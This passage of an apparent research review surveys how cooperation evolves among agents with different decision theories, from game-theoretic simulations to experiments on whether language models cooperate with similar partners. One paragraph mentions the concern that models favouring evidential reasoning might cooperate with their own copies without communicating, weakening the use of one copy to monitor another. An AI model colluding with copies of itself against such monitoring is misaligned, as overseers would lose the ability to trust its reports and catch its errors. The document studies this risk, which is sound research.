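Assortment here depends on how new dispositions spread as well as on who meets whom. Alger and Weibull imagine business students who graduate in classes of 100 and then form partnerships, each with a 50% chance of partnering with a classmate. A teacher changes the business ethics of 40 students in one class. For each of these students, 39 of the 99 classmates share the new ethics, so *r* is 0.5 × 39/99, or about 0.2.

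If students can see which class others come from, selection can favour a κ of 39/99 (about 0.39) towards classmates and 0 towards everyone else.

Suppose the teacher influences 60 students instead. If nobody can see class membership, the favoured κ is about 0.3, and students playing the standard game defect. If everyone can see it, the favoured κ towards classmates is about 0.6, so classmates cooperate with each other. Students meet in the same pattern in both cases, and only their knowledge of their partners differs.

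### Choosing partners

When types are hidden and pairing is random, *r* is 0 and selection favours selfish agents, but visible types can reverse this. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* compares ordinary Nash players with Kantian players, who choose the act they would want everyone to choose. The Kantian players do better if they can identify whom they are playing, but otherwise selection favours the Nash players.

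If agents can see each other's types, they may also want to choose their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026), a set of pairs is stable only if no two agents would both rather leave their partners and play with each other. Assortment then results from the agents' preferences.

Wang and Wu show that selfish agents can do badly in this setting. In the standard game, two selfish agents defect and earn 1 each, while agents that care about the pair's total payoff find each other, cooperate and earn 2 each.

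But caring about the total payoff can be a handicap. In the snowdrift game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the total is 3 whether one driver shovels or both do. A driver that cares only about the total is therefore content to do all the shovelling for a selfish partner, and earns 1 while the partner earns 2.

Wang and Wu identify two kinds of agent that avoid both problems when types are visible:

- **Morally constrained selfish agents** care first about the pair's total and then about their own share. One that was stuck with all the shovelling would leave, find another of its type, and toss a coin with it over who shovels. Each would then average 1.5.
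- **Parochial efficient agents** value only interactions with their own type, and in those interactions they maximise the total.

When types are hidden, only the parochial agents keep their advantage. A morally constrained agent that proposes a new partnership can't be sure which type will accept, and the new partner might play in a way that leaves the proposer worse off. A parochial agent doesn't face this risk, because it gets nothing it values from other types.

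This makes it hard to tell which hypothesis explains the cooperation. Replacing selfish agents with parochial ones changes both how agents play and whom they meet, and whom they meet changes only because their preferences do. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving selfish agents the partners that parochial agents would have chosen. The selfish agents would still defect in the standard game, so the pairing isn't enough to produce cooperation there.

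Assortment can also evolve directly. Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, let the matching process evolve along with cooperation and found that only full assortment and no assortment are stable in the long run. If that holds more widely, intermediate values such as *r* = 0.6 may be temporary unless something outside the game, such as kinship or a marketplace's rules, maintains them.

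### Competing beliefs

Agents with the same goals and the same decision procedure can still hold different beliefs. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies selection between sets of beliefs, some of which rule out the truth from the start. Agents learn from experience within the limits of their beliefs, act on what they have learned, and spread according to their actual payoffs.

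In the main example, pairs of firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each firm has private information about demand. Some new firms overestimate how similar their rivals' information is to their own. As a result, they misread market prices and misjudge how strongly output affects price, which makes them produce more aggressively.

With random pairing, these mistaken firms earn more than firms with correct beliefs, because aggression raises profits against rational rivals. If the mistaken firms meet only each other, they earn less than firms with correct beliefs, and firms with the opposite mistake earn more. Both results reverse if the firms already know how output affects price.

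He and Libgober also show that one set of beliefs can resist another when assortment is low and when it is high, but not in between. This happens because agents that learn may reach different conclusions, and so behave differently, as the population around them changes. They therefore needn't have the single assortment threshold that hardwired cooperators have in the standard game.

### A contest between FDT and CDT

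*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) tested decision theories against each other more directly. It simulated 10,000 agents of three types. Defectors always defected and stood in for CDT agents, which would also defect in a single round. Cooperators always cooperated, and FDT agents calculated what to do.

The payoffs were 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator. These are the standard game's payoffs multiplied by three, plus one, so all the thresholds stay the same.

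In each generation, agents met at random 100 times. Before each game, an agent received a signal of its partner's type. In the main run, the signal was right 90% of the time and showed each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. After the games, the program copied 1% of the agents, favouring those with high payoffs, and removed 1%, favouring those with low payoffs. It also changed 0.1% of agents to a random type.

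An FDT agent combined the signal with the share of each type in the population to estimate whom it was facing. It then assumed that another FDT agent that had received the same signal would make the same choice. With the three types equally common and 90% accuracy, it cooperated when the signal indicated FDT and defected otherwise. The average payoffs in the first generation were:

| | Against Defectors | Against Cooperators | Against FDT agents | Overall |
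|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT agents** | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| **Defectors** | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| **Cooperators** | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than Defectors against the other two types, because a wrong signal sometimes leads them to cooperate. They more than make up for this when they meet each other. In the simulation, they took over the population.

Topper then varied the signal's accuracy. At 60% and below, FDT agents always defected and did no better than Defectors. At around 65%, they eventually took over. FDT agents also did well in six runs at 90% accuracy with random prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

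### Why the switch comes near 65%

Suppose an FDT agent has received a signal that its partner is FDT. Its choice matches its partner's only if the partner really is FDT and has also received an accurate signal. In that case, cooperating earns 7 instead of 4. Otherwise the partner's choice doesn't depend on the agent's, and cooperating costs 3. The agent therefore cooperates when

(chance that the partner is FDT) × (accuracy of the signal) > 1/2

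This is the threshold for *s* again, with the product on the left in place of *s*.

The chance that the partner is FDT depends on how common FDT agents are. Let *f* be their share of the population and *p* the accuracy. An FDT partner produces an FDT signal with probability *p*, and any other partner produces one by mistake with probability (1 − *p*)/2. The chance that a partner with an FDT signal really is FDT is therefore

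*fp* / (*fp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)/2)

If the three types are equally common, this chance equals *p*, so the agent cooperates when *p*² > 1/2, which requires an accuracy of at least 71%. If only FDT agents and Defectors remain, in equal numbers, the chance rises to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The agent then cooperates when 2*p*²/(1 + *p*) > 1/2, which requires an accuracy of about 64%.

We can also fix the accuracy and ask how common FDT agents must be before they start to cooperate:

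| Accuracy of the signal | Share of FDT agents needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | never enough |
| 60% | 62.5% |
| 65% | 47% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 90% | 6.5% |

This explains the results for different accuracies. At 65% accuracy, FDT agents begin as a third of the population and defect. The Cooperators die out, leaving FDT agents and Defectors with about half the population each. That is just above the 47% FDT agents need, so they begin to cooperate with each other and take over. At 60% accuracy, they would need 62.5%, which they could reach only by luck.

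### A run that doesn't fit

Topper also started a population with around nine Defectors for every FDT agent. The FDT agents still took over within 1,500 generations. Topper reports that they began to cooperate with each other only when the two types were about equally common.

The formula instead predicts that, at 90% accuracy, FDT agents will cooperate once they are 6.5% of the population, so at around 10% they should have cooperated from the start. They should also have spread, because with nine Defectors for every FDT agent, an FDT agent that cooperates when it gets an FDT signal averages about 0.1 more than a Defector in Topper's payoffs. Yet when Topper turned mutation off, the ratio stayed at around 9 to 1.

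Topper doesn't explain the difference. The program may have used a stricter rule than the paper's, or estimated the population shares differently.

The run is also weaker evidence that FDT can invade than it seems. If FDT agents defect while they are rare, they earn the same as Defectors and have no advantage. Their numbers grow because mutation turns agents into random types, so as long as Defectors are more common, more Defectors become FDT agents than FDT agents become Defectors. Mutation would do the same for any type that defected while it was rare.

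### Does FDT never do worse than CDT?

Topper argues that FDT agents can't do worse than CDT agents in this game, because they cooperate only when they expect to gain from it. This is true of the agents in the paper, but it depends on how they calculate the expected gain.

Topper's agents consider only the case in which they receive an FDT signal. But if all FDT agents cooperate on that signal, an FDT agent also benefits when its own signal is wrong, because its partner may still recognise it and cooperate. An agent that chose one rule for all FDT agents would count this benefit and so would cooperate at lower signal accuracies.

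In an equal mix of FDT agents and Defectors, with signals that are 55% accurate, everyone earns 1 under the standard game's payoffs if the FDT agents defect. If the FDT agents instead cooperate whenever the signal indicates another FDT agent, they average 1.16. Defectors gain even more, averaging 1.23, because wrong signals lead FDT agents to cooperate with them. The FDT agents would therefore earn more than before but still become a smaller share of the population. Selection favours types that earn more than others, and an agent that simply tries to earn as much as it can may still earn less than its competitors.

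### Missing controls

Topper's simulation doesn't include a simple rule such as "cooperate if the signal matches my own type". When the signal is 90% accurate, agents hardwired to follow this rule would act exactly as FDT agents do, without reasoning about shared decision procedures, so they would also average 6.8 in the first generation. The result therefore shows that cooperating selectively with one's own type beats always defecting, but it doesn't show that functional reasoning causes the advantage.

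When the signal is weak, reasoning would help Topper's FDT agents at some accuracies and hurt them at others, compared with the simple rule. With equal numbers of matching agents and Defectors, the simple rule breaks even at 60% accuracy and loses below that, while FDT agents defect and lose nothing. Between 60% and 64%, the simple rule would do better, because it earns more than Defectors while FDT agents are still defecting.

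Topper also left out EDT agents because of EDT's problems and unpopularity. An EDT agent with the same beliefs as an FDT agent about how its choice relates to its partner's would cooperate in the same cases, so the simulation can't provide evidence for FDT over EDT.

No type in the simulation sends the FDT signal and then defects. In a population of FDT agents with 90% accuracy, a rare mimic that did so would earn 9.4, while the FDT agents would earn 6.7. Mimics would spread until FDT agents made up less than about 56% of those sending the signal. FDT agents that knew how common mimics were would then stop cooperating. Topper's conclusion that FDT is invulnerable to invasion therefore holds only against the types in the simulation.

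Finally, agents always met at random, so we can't tell from the simulation whether changing the matching would have made more difference than changing how agents decide. Their acts were still strongly assorted. With equal numbers of FDT agents and Defectors and 90% accuracy, a cooperator's partner cooperates 85% of the time and a defector's partner 5% of the time, so *r* is about 0.8. This assortment comes entirely from agents responding to signals.

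Another limitation Topper mentions is that FDT agents defect whenever the signal is wrong, even when the whole population is FDT and they know it. They therefore average 6.7 instead of 7. Topper suggests that a better model would have agents act on what they believe, regardless of which signal led them to believe it.

### Two games without a dilemma

Topper ran two more contests, both less relevant to cooperation. One was a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and a predictor fills the larger one only if it expects the agent to leave the smaller one. With a predictor that was right 99% of the time, FDT agents took over quickly, even when the population began with none. The causal theorists' objection to the original problem applies here too.

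In the other game, agents tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, though some guessed at random. FDT agents settled at about 78% of the population and CDT agents at 22%. However, Topper's CDT agents ignored the other CDT agents when they estimated the average. CDT doesn't require this, because a causal reasoner can predict others without thinking it influences them. Topper acknowledges that this model of CDT is rather shallow.

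### Rational agents with evolving beliefs

In *Evolving useful delusions*, Artem Kaznatcheev and colleagues took the opposite approach to Topper's. The agents all chose by comparing expected payoffs, but their perceptions of the game could evolve.

The simulation placed 500 agents on a random network, where each had three neighbours. Each agent inherited a possibly wrong belief about the payoffs and learned from experience how often partners cooperated when it cooperated and when it defected. It then chose the act that looked better. In each cycle, 10% of agents died, and their neighbours competed for the empty places based on their actual payoffs.

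This is death–birth updating with *k* = 3, so the rule for networks predicts cooperation when *b*/*c* is above 3. The results roughly matched that prediction. When *b*/*c* was about 4.3, most agents evolved false beliefs that made cooperating the only sensible act, and none evolved accurate beliefs about the prisoner's dilemma. When *b*/*c* was about 2.1, most agents evolved accurate beliefs about the game and defected. The standard game has a ratio of 2, which is also below 3, so the rule doesn't predict cooperation there either.

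In the cooperative population, an agent that saw the true payoffs could have exploited its neighbours and earned more for a while. But its offspring would have settled nearby and exploited each other. So the network favoured agents with false beliefs over agents that reasoned equally well from true ones.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues let a second trait evolve, which they call quasi-magical thinking. After each game, an agent with this trait worked out what it would have done in its partner's place and counted that as an observation of another partner. Suppose an agent has cooperated in five games and defected in five, and its partners cooperated in three of the five games in each case. Without the trait, it estimates a 57% chance that its partner will cooperate, whatever it does itself. With the trait, it estimates 75% if it cooperates and 33% if it defects.

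As experience accumulates, the gap between these two estimates approaches 1/2, however often partners cooperate. The bias therefore works much like a built-in belief that *s* is just under 1/2, and it can make cooperation look worthwhile when *b* is more than about twice *c*.

When only this bias could evolve, cooperation increased in friendly environments, but less than when perceptions of the payoffs could evolve. One reason may be that agents start with the same estimate for both acts, so the bias has no effect until they have some experience. When only perceptions could evolve, cooperation persisted even at ratios somewhat below 3. When both traits could evolve, the switch from cooperation to defection came closest to the predicted point.

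This is some evidence that selection can produce something like evidential reasoning, but also that cooperation may evolve in easier ways. The simulation used only one kind of network, so it doesn't measure how much the network mattered. Kaznatcheev and colleagues argue, however, that without any such structure, cooperation would not emerge in the prisoner's dilemma under any reasonable model of the agents' minds.

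### AI agents that copy their partners

In a mixed population, a designer may be able to choose how the AI agents behave but not how the other players do. Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami (2024) simulated this in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they paid. The players' strategies evolved, while the AI agents either always cooperated, cooperated with a probability that the players controlled, or copied what players did.

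Only copying made cooperation evolve at a lower multiplication factor. In a simplified group of five, for example, a player that contributes 1 gets back a fifth of the multiplied amount, so contributing is worthwhile only if the factor is above 5. If two of the other members are AI agents that always contribute, the player receives the same extra amount whether it contributes or not, so the threshold stays at 5.

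Letting players control the AI agents doesn't help in this example either, because a player can set its agents to pay and still keep its own money. But if the two AI agents copy the player, paying adds 3 to the pot instead of 1. The player gets back three-fifths of the factor, so paying is worthwhile when the factor is above about 1.7.

Adding reliable cooperators to a population therefore doesn't necessarily make anyone else cooperate, but adding partners that respond to a player's choice can. The players don't have to reason evidentially for this to work. In the simplified group, a CDT agent that knew about the copying would also pay, because its payment causes the other two payments.

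## Do language models cooperate because of how they reason about similar agents?

Researchers know how simulated agents decide because they programmed the decision procedure, but nobody programs a decision theory into a language model. To find out how a language model decides, researchers ask it about decision theory, change what they tell it about its partner, and read the reasoning it writes before it answers.

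By default, current models defect in one-shot dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues found that this holds whether or not the models reason first, and they cite other work in which better reasoners cooperate less. These results don't rule out evidential reasoning, because an EDT agent that knew nothing about its partner would defect too. We need to know what models do when they learn that their partner is similar to them.

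### What models think of decision theory

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, published in 2024 by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, covers situations where an agent's choice is evidence of what a predictor or a similar agent does. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the dataset has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers. They typically ask what causal decision theory (CDT) would recommend in some scenario, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

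Models that did better on the capability questions also tended to favour EDT's recommendations over CDT's. Kundu and colleagues mention that Anthropic later reported the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.7. The pattern appears again in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic also found that a given model agrees with EDT more often when it can use more computation to answer. This is better evidence than a comparison between models, because the training is the same at every level of computation.

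It isn't clear why capability and attitudes are correlated. Perhaps all models lean towards EDT equally, and capable ones are better at working out which answer it favours. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this and found that general capability still predicted a model's attitudes after they accounted for how well it understood the scenario. Training data may also matter. The correlation between capability and rejecting CDT is 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only about 0.55 among OpenAI's, which is odd if understanding decision theory is enough to make a model reject CDT.

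"Agreement with EDT" is also a slightly misleading label, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory recommends. In 90 it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10. Anthropic had no expert labels to check whether Mythos 5 was right about FDT. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol directly which theory was correct, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. The attitude scores are therefore better evidence that models reject CDT than that they accept EDT.

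Anthropic is interested in this partly because models that favour EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. But a model could favour EDT in a quiz and still defect when it is trying to earn points.

### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues gave each model the payoffs of the standard game and told it to maximise its own points. They then told it how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and asked for a probability of cooperating. They sampled each decision ten times, so a cooperation rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

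The prompt's wording took several attempts. When it described the model only as similar to its opponent, some models took this to mean their answers were correlated, while others speculated about shared style or values. The final version defines similarity as how alike the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same problem. It also states that each agent is independently trying to maximise its own points and that both see the score.

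Six models never cooperated at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

GPT-4o, a much older model, mixed its choices at every score and cooperated only a little more as the score rose. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but at higher scores its cooperation fell back to 0%.

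Haiku's written reasoning suggests why. In one sample at 80%, Haiku used similarity to compare its two options. It calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. In another sample, at 100%, it wrote that defection was dominant and that a partner who reasoned identically would reach the same conclusion, so both would defect. There it chose by dominance and used similarity only to predict its partner, as a CDT agent would. GPT 5.4 mini also argued that defection was dominant and that an identical partner would defect too.

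Both exceptions among the newer models are small and cheap. If the trend in the Newcomb-like dataset carries over to behaviour, larger models from the same families should be less likely to reason causally, but Kundu and colleagues didn't test them.

### Where should the switch come?

Kundu and colleagues' similarity theory predicts a switch at 50% in the standard game. Haiku's calculation at 80% implies a threshold of 75% because it treats the score as the probability of a match. The two readings make different assumptions about a partner that doesn't match.

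Suppose the score is 60%. If the partner defects the other 40% of the time, cooperating earns 1.2 and defecting earns 1. If the partner instead does the opposite of the model 40% of the time, cooperating still earns 1.2 but defecting earns 1.8. Kundu and colleagues found that models usually assumed the partner would otherwise defect, though in a few samples they assumed it would do the opposite.

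The switch points in the standard game can't tell us which reading is more common. The lowest score tested above 50% was 60%, and the lowest above 75% was 80%, so the observed range covers both. The readings come apart when a partner's cooperation is worth more:

| Mutual cooperation / lone defector | Threshold if partner otherwise defects | Threshold if partner otherwise does the opposite | Scores where models reached full or nearly full cooperation |
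|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 | 50% | 75% | 60–80% (six models) |
| 5 / 6 | 20% | 60% | 10–30% (three models) |
| 10 / 11 | 10% | 55% | 10–30% (three models) |

In the games with higher payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once scores reached 10–30%. That is close to the similarity theory's predicted threshold and far below the other theory's. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 changes neither predicted threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' behavior.

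This is the best evidence that these models work out what similarity implies, because a vague tendency to be nice to similar partners wouldn't explain why the switch moves to about the right place. But niceness would explain it if a model gave its partner's payoff a weight equal to the similarity score, since the model would then switch at the same points. Evolved agents are ambiguous in the same way. They can look like selfish agents who reason evidentially or like agents who reason causally and care about their partners.

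Kundu and colleagues used another language model to look for 17 kinds of justification in the models' written reasoning. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout, and maximising the players' total payoff was mostly absent. As the score rose, up to 96% of the reasoning included what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision and should choose with that in mind. The models were told to maximise points, which makes self-interested reasoning unsurprising but also makes it less likely that they cooperated because they cared about the other players.

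More reasoning brought behaviour closer to the theory. Kundu and colleagues used a low reasoning setting in the main experiment wherever they could control it. At a high setting, Gemini defected below 50%, was indifferent at 50% and always cooperated above it. Some of the gap between the predicted 50% and the observed 60–80% may therefore come from too little reasoning.

### More players and other games

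In the three-player version, a public goods game, each player can pay 1 into a pot that is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. A player that pays gets 0.5 of its own money back. If each of the other two copies its choice with probability *s*, it also gets back *s* on average, so paying is worthwhile when *s* is above 1/2, the same predicted threshold as with two players.

The models cooperated much less than that. Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity onward, but DeepSeek and Gemma never paid more than 42% of the time, and Gemma paid only at a score of 100%. Claude stopped cooperating. The models may have kept the money because, as Kundu and colleagues point out, at 50% similarity there is only a 25% chance that both other players follow. That isn't a good reason, because in this game one follower is worth exactly half as much as two. If the models were applying the similarity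 theory, most of them applied it incorrectly.

The game of chicken shows that a model can also interpret the same similarity score differently in different games. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each loses 10. At most scores Gemma always swerved, but at 0% it always went straight. The rationale was that a completely different partner wouldn't make the same choice, so going straight was safe. This treats 0% as a guarantee that the partner will do the opposite, whereas in the prisoner's dilemmas with higher payoffs, Gemma had behaved as if a dissimilar partner would defect.

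### Scores that shouldn't matter

Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they learned only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. If they cooperated because similarity is evidence about their partner, they should have ignored the score, since it gave them no evidence.

Kundu and colleagues also told models where the score had supposedly come from, such as exam questions, moral dilemmas, personality tests, Newcomb-like problems, die rolls or coin tosses. The prompt encouraged models to consider whether the source was relevant, but it made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the score rose, even when told it came from dice or coins. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

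One possible reason is that the basic prompt introduces the score as "the twist", which suggests that the score should affect the answer. A model may then calculate correctly with a number it should have ignored. That would fit both the well-placed switch points and the response to noise.

Wording affected some models too. Kundu and colleagues described the agents by their difference instead of their similarity, so that "80% similar" became "20% different" or "20% dissimilar". Gemini hardly changed and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected. Both wordings gave the same information, so an agent that consistently followed EDT would have made the same choice under either.

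Claude Haiku 4.5 is the least consistent of the models. Once Kundu and colleagues named a source for the score, Claude's cooperation no longer collapsed at scores near 100%, and it mostly cooperated at scores of 60% and above. We can't really say that it follows CDT or EDT, since a small change in the prompt can switch it between the two.

### What happens when the scores are real?

The similarity scores so far were invented. Kundu and colleagues then used two methods to measure how similar five models were, and had the models play each other with the measured scores. One measure was mostly how often two models gave the same answers. For the other, a model read its partner's answers and reasoning and rated how similar they were to its own, without seeing its own answers.

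The average payoffs below would be 1 if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated:

| Questions used | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The exam gives the clearest comparison because the same five models played the same game, and cooperation nearly vanished or mostly survived depending on who calculated their similarity score. The models' answers often differed because the questions were hard, but when the models read each other's work, they judged themselves much more alike. Neither score directly measures whether two models will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

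The highest average, 1.80, came from ratings based only on the partner's explanations of its answers to the personality questions. The average would also be exactly 1.80 if GPT 5.4 mini always defected and the other four models always cooperated. GPT 5.4 mini would then average 2.6 and the others 1.6, counting games between copies, so a high average can hide exploitation. A model that relies on a high score and cooperates with GPT 5.4 mini gets nothing, like the EDT agent in a well-mixed population that wrongly expects its partner to match it.

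### Shared reasoning or shared identity?

A model might also cooperate with a similar partner out of something like loyalty to its own kind. Kundu and colleagues mention earlier work in which models changed how much they contributed to a repeated public goods game when they learned they were playing with their own named model.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel tested whether models cooperate with copies of themselves because they recognise themselves or because they infer that the partner will choose alike. Across over 200,000 decisions by seven models, they varied whether the partner was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a different model whose choice was correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, which shows that the cooperation came from the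 inference rather than from self-recognition.

This is good evidence against loyalty, and both EDT and FDT would predict it if the stranger reasons in the same way. But it doesn't show which theory describes the models better. To find out, we would need a partner whose choices are correlated with the model's for some reason other than shared reasoning, such as a habit from the same training data.

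Model families also differed a lot. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different families in opposite directions, perhaps because they differ in which choice they treat as rational. Observations of a model in 5 to 10 scenarios could be used to predict about half the variation in its behaviour in new ones. Models therefore have fairly stable tendencies, but a designer can't assume that one model's tendencies apply to another.

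### Similarity that agents work out for themselves

Agents in a real market would probably have to judge similarity from their partners' behavior, without being given a similarity score. In 2026, Meulemans and colleagues reported that agents built on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) make this kind of judgment. When these agents planned optimally in simple social dilemmas, they consistently reached stable cooperation, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection.

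Meulemans and colleagues explain this with their theory of embedded agents. If an agent's planning starts to favour cooperation, that is already evidence about how a similar partner will decide. For agents like this, they propose replacing the Nash equilibrium with an "embedded equilibrium".

This is consistent with the finding that models defect in one-shot games. Agents can infer from their history with a partner that it is similar to them, but models in a plain one-shot game have no evidence from which to infer this.

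It is harder to show that evidential reasoning produces the cooperation, because a conventional Bayesian agent with a false causal belief can also learn to cooperate, as Meulemans and colleagues showed in 2025. The experiments by Kundu and colleagues are a better test because they have only one round, so there is no earlier move to copy or reward.

### Does the written reasoning produce the choice?

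Most of these models write an argument and then make the choice it supports. The argument might cause the choice, or the model might already be inclined to cooperate and write an argument that fits.

Gemini's results at different reasoning settings are the most direct evidence. At the lowest setting, Kundu and colleagues asked for a decision without written reasoning, and Gemini still defected at low scores and cooperated at high ones. The basic pattern therefore doesn't depend on written reasoning. Writing does seem to help, since extended reasoning made the switch from defection to cooperation sharper and moved it to 50%, but a model can presumably do a rough version of the calculation without writing it down.

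Other samples show that the same premises can lead to different choices. In two samples at a score of 50%, Kimi correctly calculated that cooperating and defecting were worth the same. It cooperated in one because similarity made mutual cooperation attainable, and defected in the other because defection was safer if the score was slightly wrong. This split is not very surprising, since the options were tied. Gemma's samples at 60% are stronger evidence because the evidential calculation favors cooperation there. Gemma cooperated on that basis in some samples, but in another it used the dominance argument and defected.

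Gemma's choice matched whichever argument appeared in the text. The argument could have produced the choice, or something earlier in the model's processing could have determined both. A more direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would replace the model's argument midway with one for the opposite choice and see whether the choice changed too.

### Training a model towards CDT

Training can also change how a model reasons about its copies. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns more reward, might push models towards CDT. Researchers tested this possibility on Kimi K2.6, one of the six models that cooperated fully at 100% similarity.

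Kimi played 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself, with the standard game's payoffs reduced by 1. It gave 16 answers to each version, and each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer is paired with 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it averages 0.47. A defecting answer is paired with 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it averages 1.6. Defecting answers score higher in every mixed group, so training makes them more common until nearly all answers defect and score close to 0.

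This is almost exactly a well-mixed population. Assortment is −1/15, slightly below zero because no answer plays against itself. If the researchers had graded each answer against an identical one, cooperating would have scored 1 and defecting 0, and training would have favoured cooperation. So the way the researchers matched answers determined which decision theory training rewarded.

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT was the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in the Newcomb-like dataset, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Kimi never agreed before training that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, but it agreed 18 times out of 20 afterwards.

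The new attitude was inconsistent. When the researchers asked whether an online community that favours cooperation in this game was recommending something irrational, Kimi still answered no every time, and its reasoning often ended in agreement with the community.

The grades depended only on whether Kimi cooperated, yet its views on abstract questions also changed. This suggests that its choices and its reasoning are connected. But training made each whole answer, including its written argument, more or less likely, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the reasoning changed the choices or the other way round.

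The researchers also designed the training to make the effect easy to observe. Developers are unlikely to train a commercial model on repeated games against a copy of itself. The pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier in more ordinary multi-agent training, but there may also be far more of that training, and nobody has a good estimate of the overall effect.

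## How much do partners, networks and rules change cooperation among AI agents?

The cleanest test of the population hypothesis would give the same agents different partners and change nothing else. Most experiments on AI agents don't do this, because changing an agent's partners during training also changes how it decides, and changing the network or group size often changes what the agents can see or earn.

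### Learning with varied partners

Weis and colleagues trained agents that learned to cooperate in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma when half their games were against other learners and half against simple fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random, so a learner might meet anything from an opponent that almost always cooperated to one that almost always defected. The learner could see the full history of the current game but had to work out what kind of opponent it was facing.

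Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps, and they tested each step in a separate experiment.

1. **Agents learn to adapt.** An agent that trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response. Its neural network stayed the same during the game, and only the history it was responding to changed. This ability is known as in-context learning.
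2. **Adaptive agents are open to extortion.** The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make cooperation just worthwhile for its partner while keeping most of the gains.
3. **Two extorters push each other towards cooperation.** When two agents that had learned extortion played each other, both became more cooperative during each game, and further training strengthened the change.

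Suppose an extorter in the standard game cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always defects earns about 1 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 1.6, so an adaptive partner learns to cooperate. The extorter then earns 2.2. If two extorters followed this rule rigidly, cooperation would die out, because each would cooperate only 80% as often as the other did in the round before. But if they also adapted, each one's best response to the other's rule would be to cooperate every time.

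This explanation fits the two control experiments that ended in defection. In one, agents learned their partner's identity at the start and had no need to adapt during the game, so other agents couldn't extort them. In the other, agents trained only against another learner, so they never met the varied partners that make adapting worthwhile. This second control is weaker evidence because the researchers also left out an initial stage of training on games between fixed strategies.

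The learning algorithm stayed the same when the partners changed, and cooperation emerged with two algorithms. But the agents learned different policies, so the experiment didn't hold the decision procedure fixed. The training population affected cooperation by changing how the agents decided.

### Language models on networks

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) put 50 agents on several kinds of network. The agents all ran the small language model Llama-3.2-3B, and Qiu's prompts gave them the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types to make them differ. Each agent played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with every neighbour and could treat each neighbour differently. The payoffs were *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.

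| Network | Mutual cooperation over 20 rounds | Mutual cooperation over 100 rounds | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (four neighbours each) | 48% | 52% | 0.09 |
| Small-world, 10% of links rewired | 46% | 46% | 0.34 |
| Small-world, 50% of links rewired | 37% | 44% | 0.14 |
| Uneven, with a few hubs | 42% | 47% | 0.26 |

Clustering is roughly the chance that two neighbours of the same agent are also linked to each other. A small-world network starts as a ring of agents linked to those nearby, and random rewiring then creates shortcuts across the ring.

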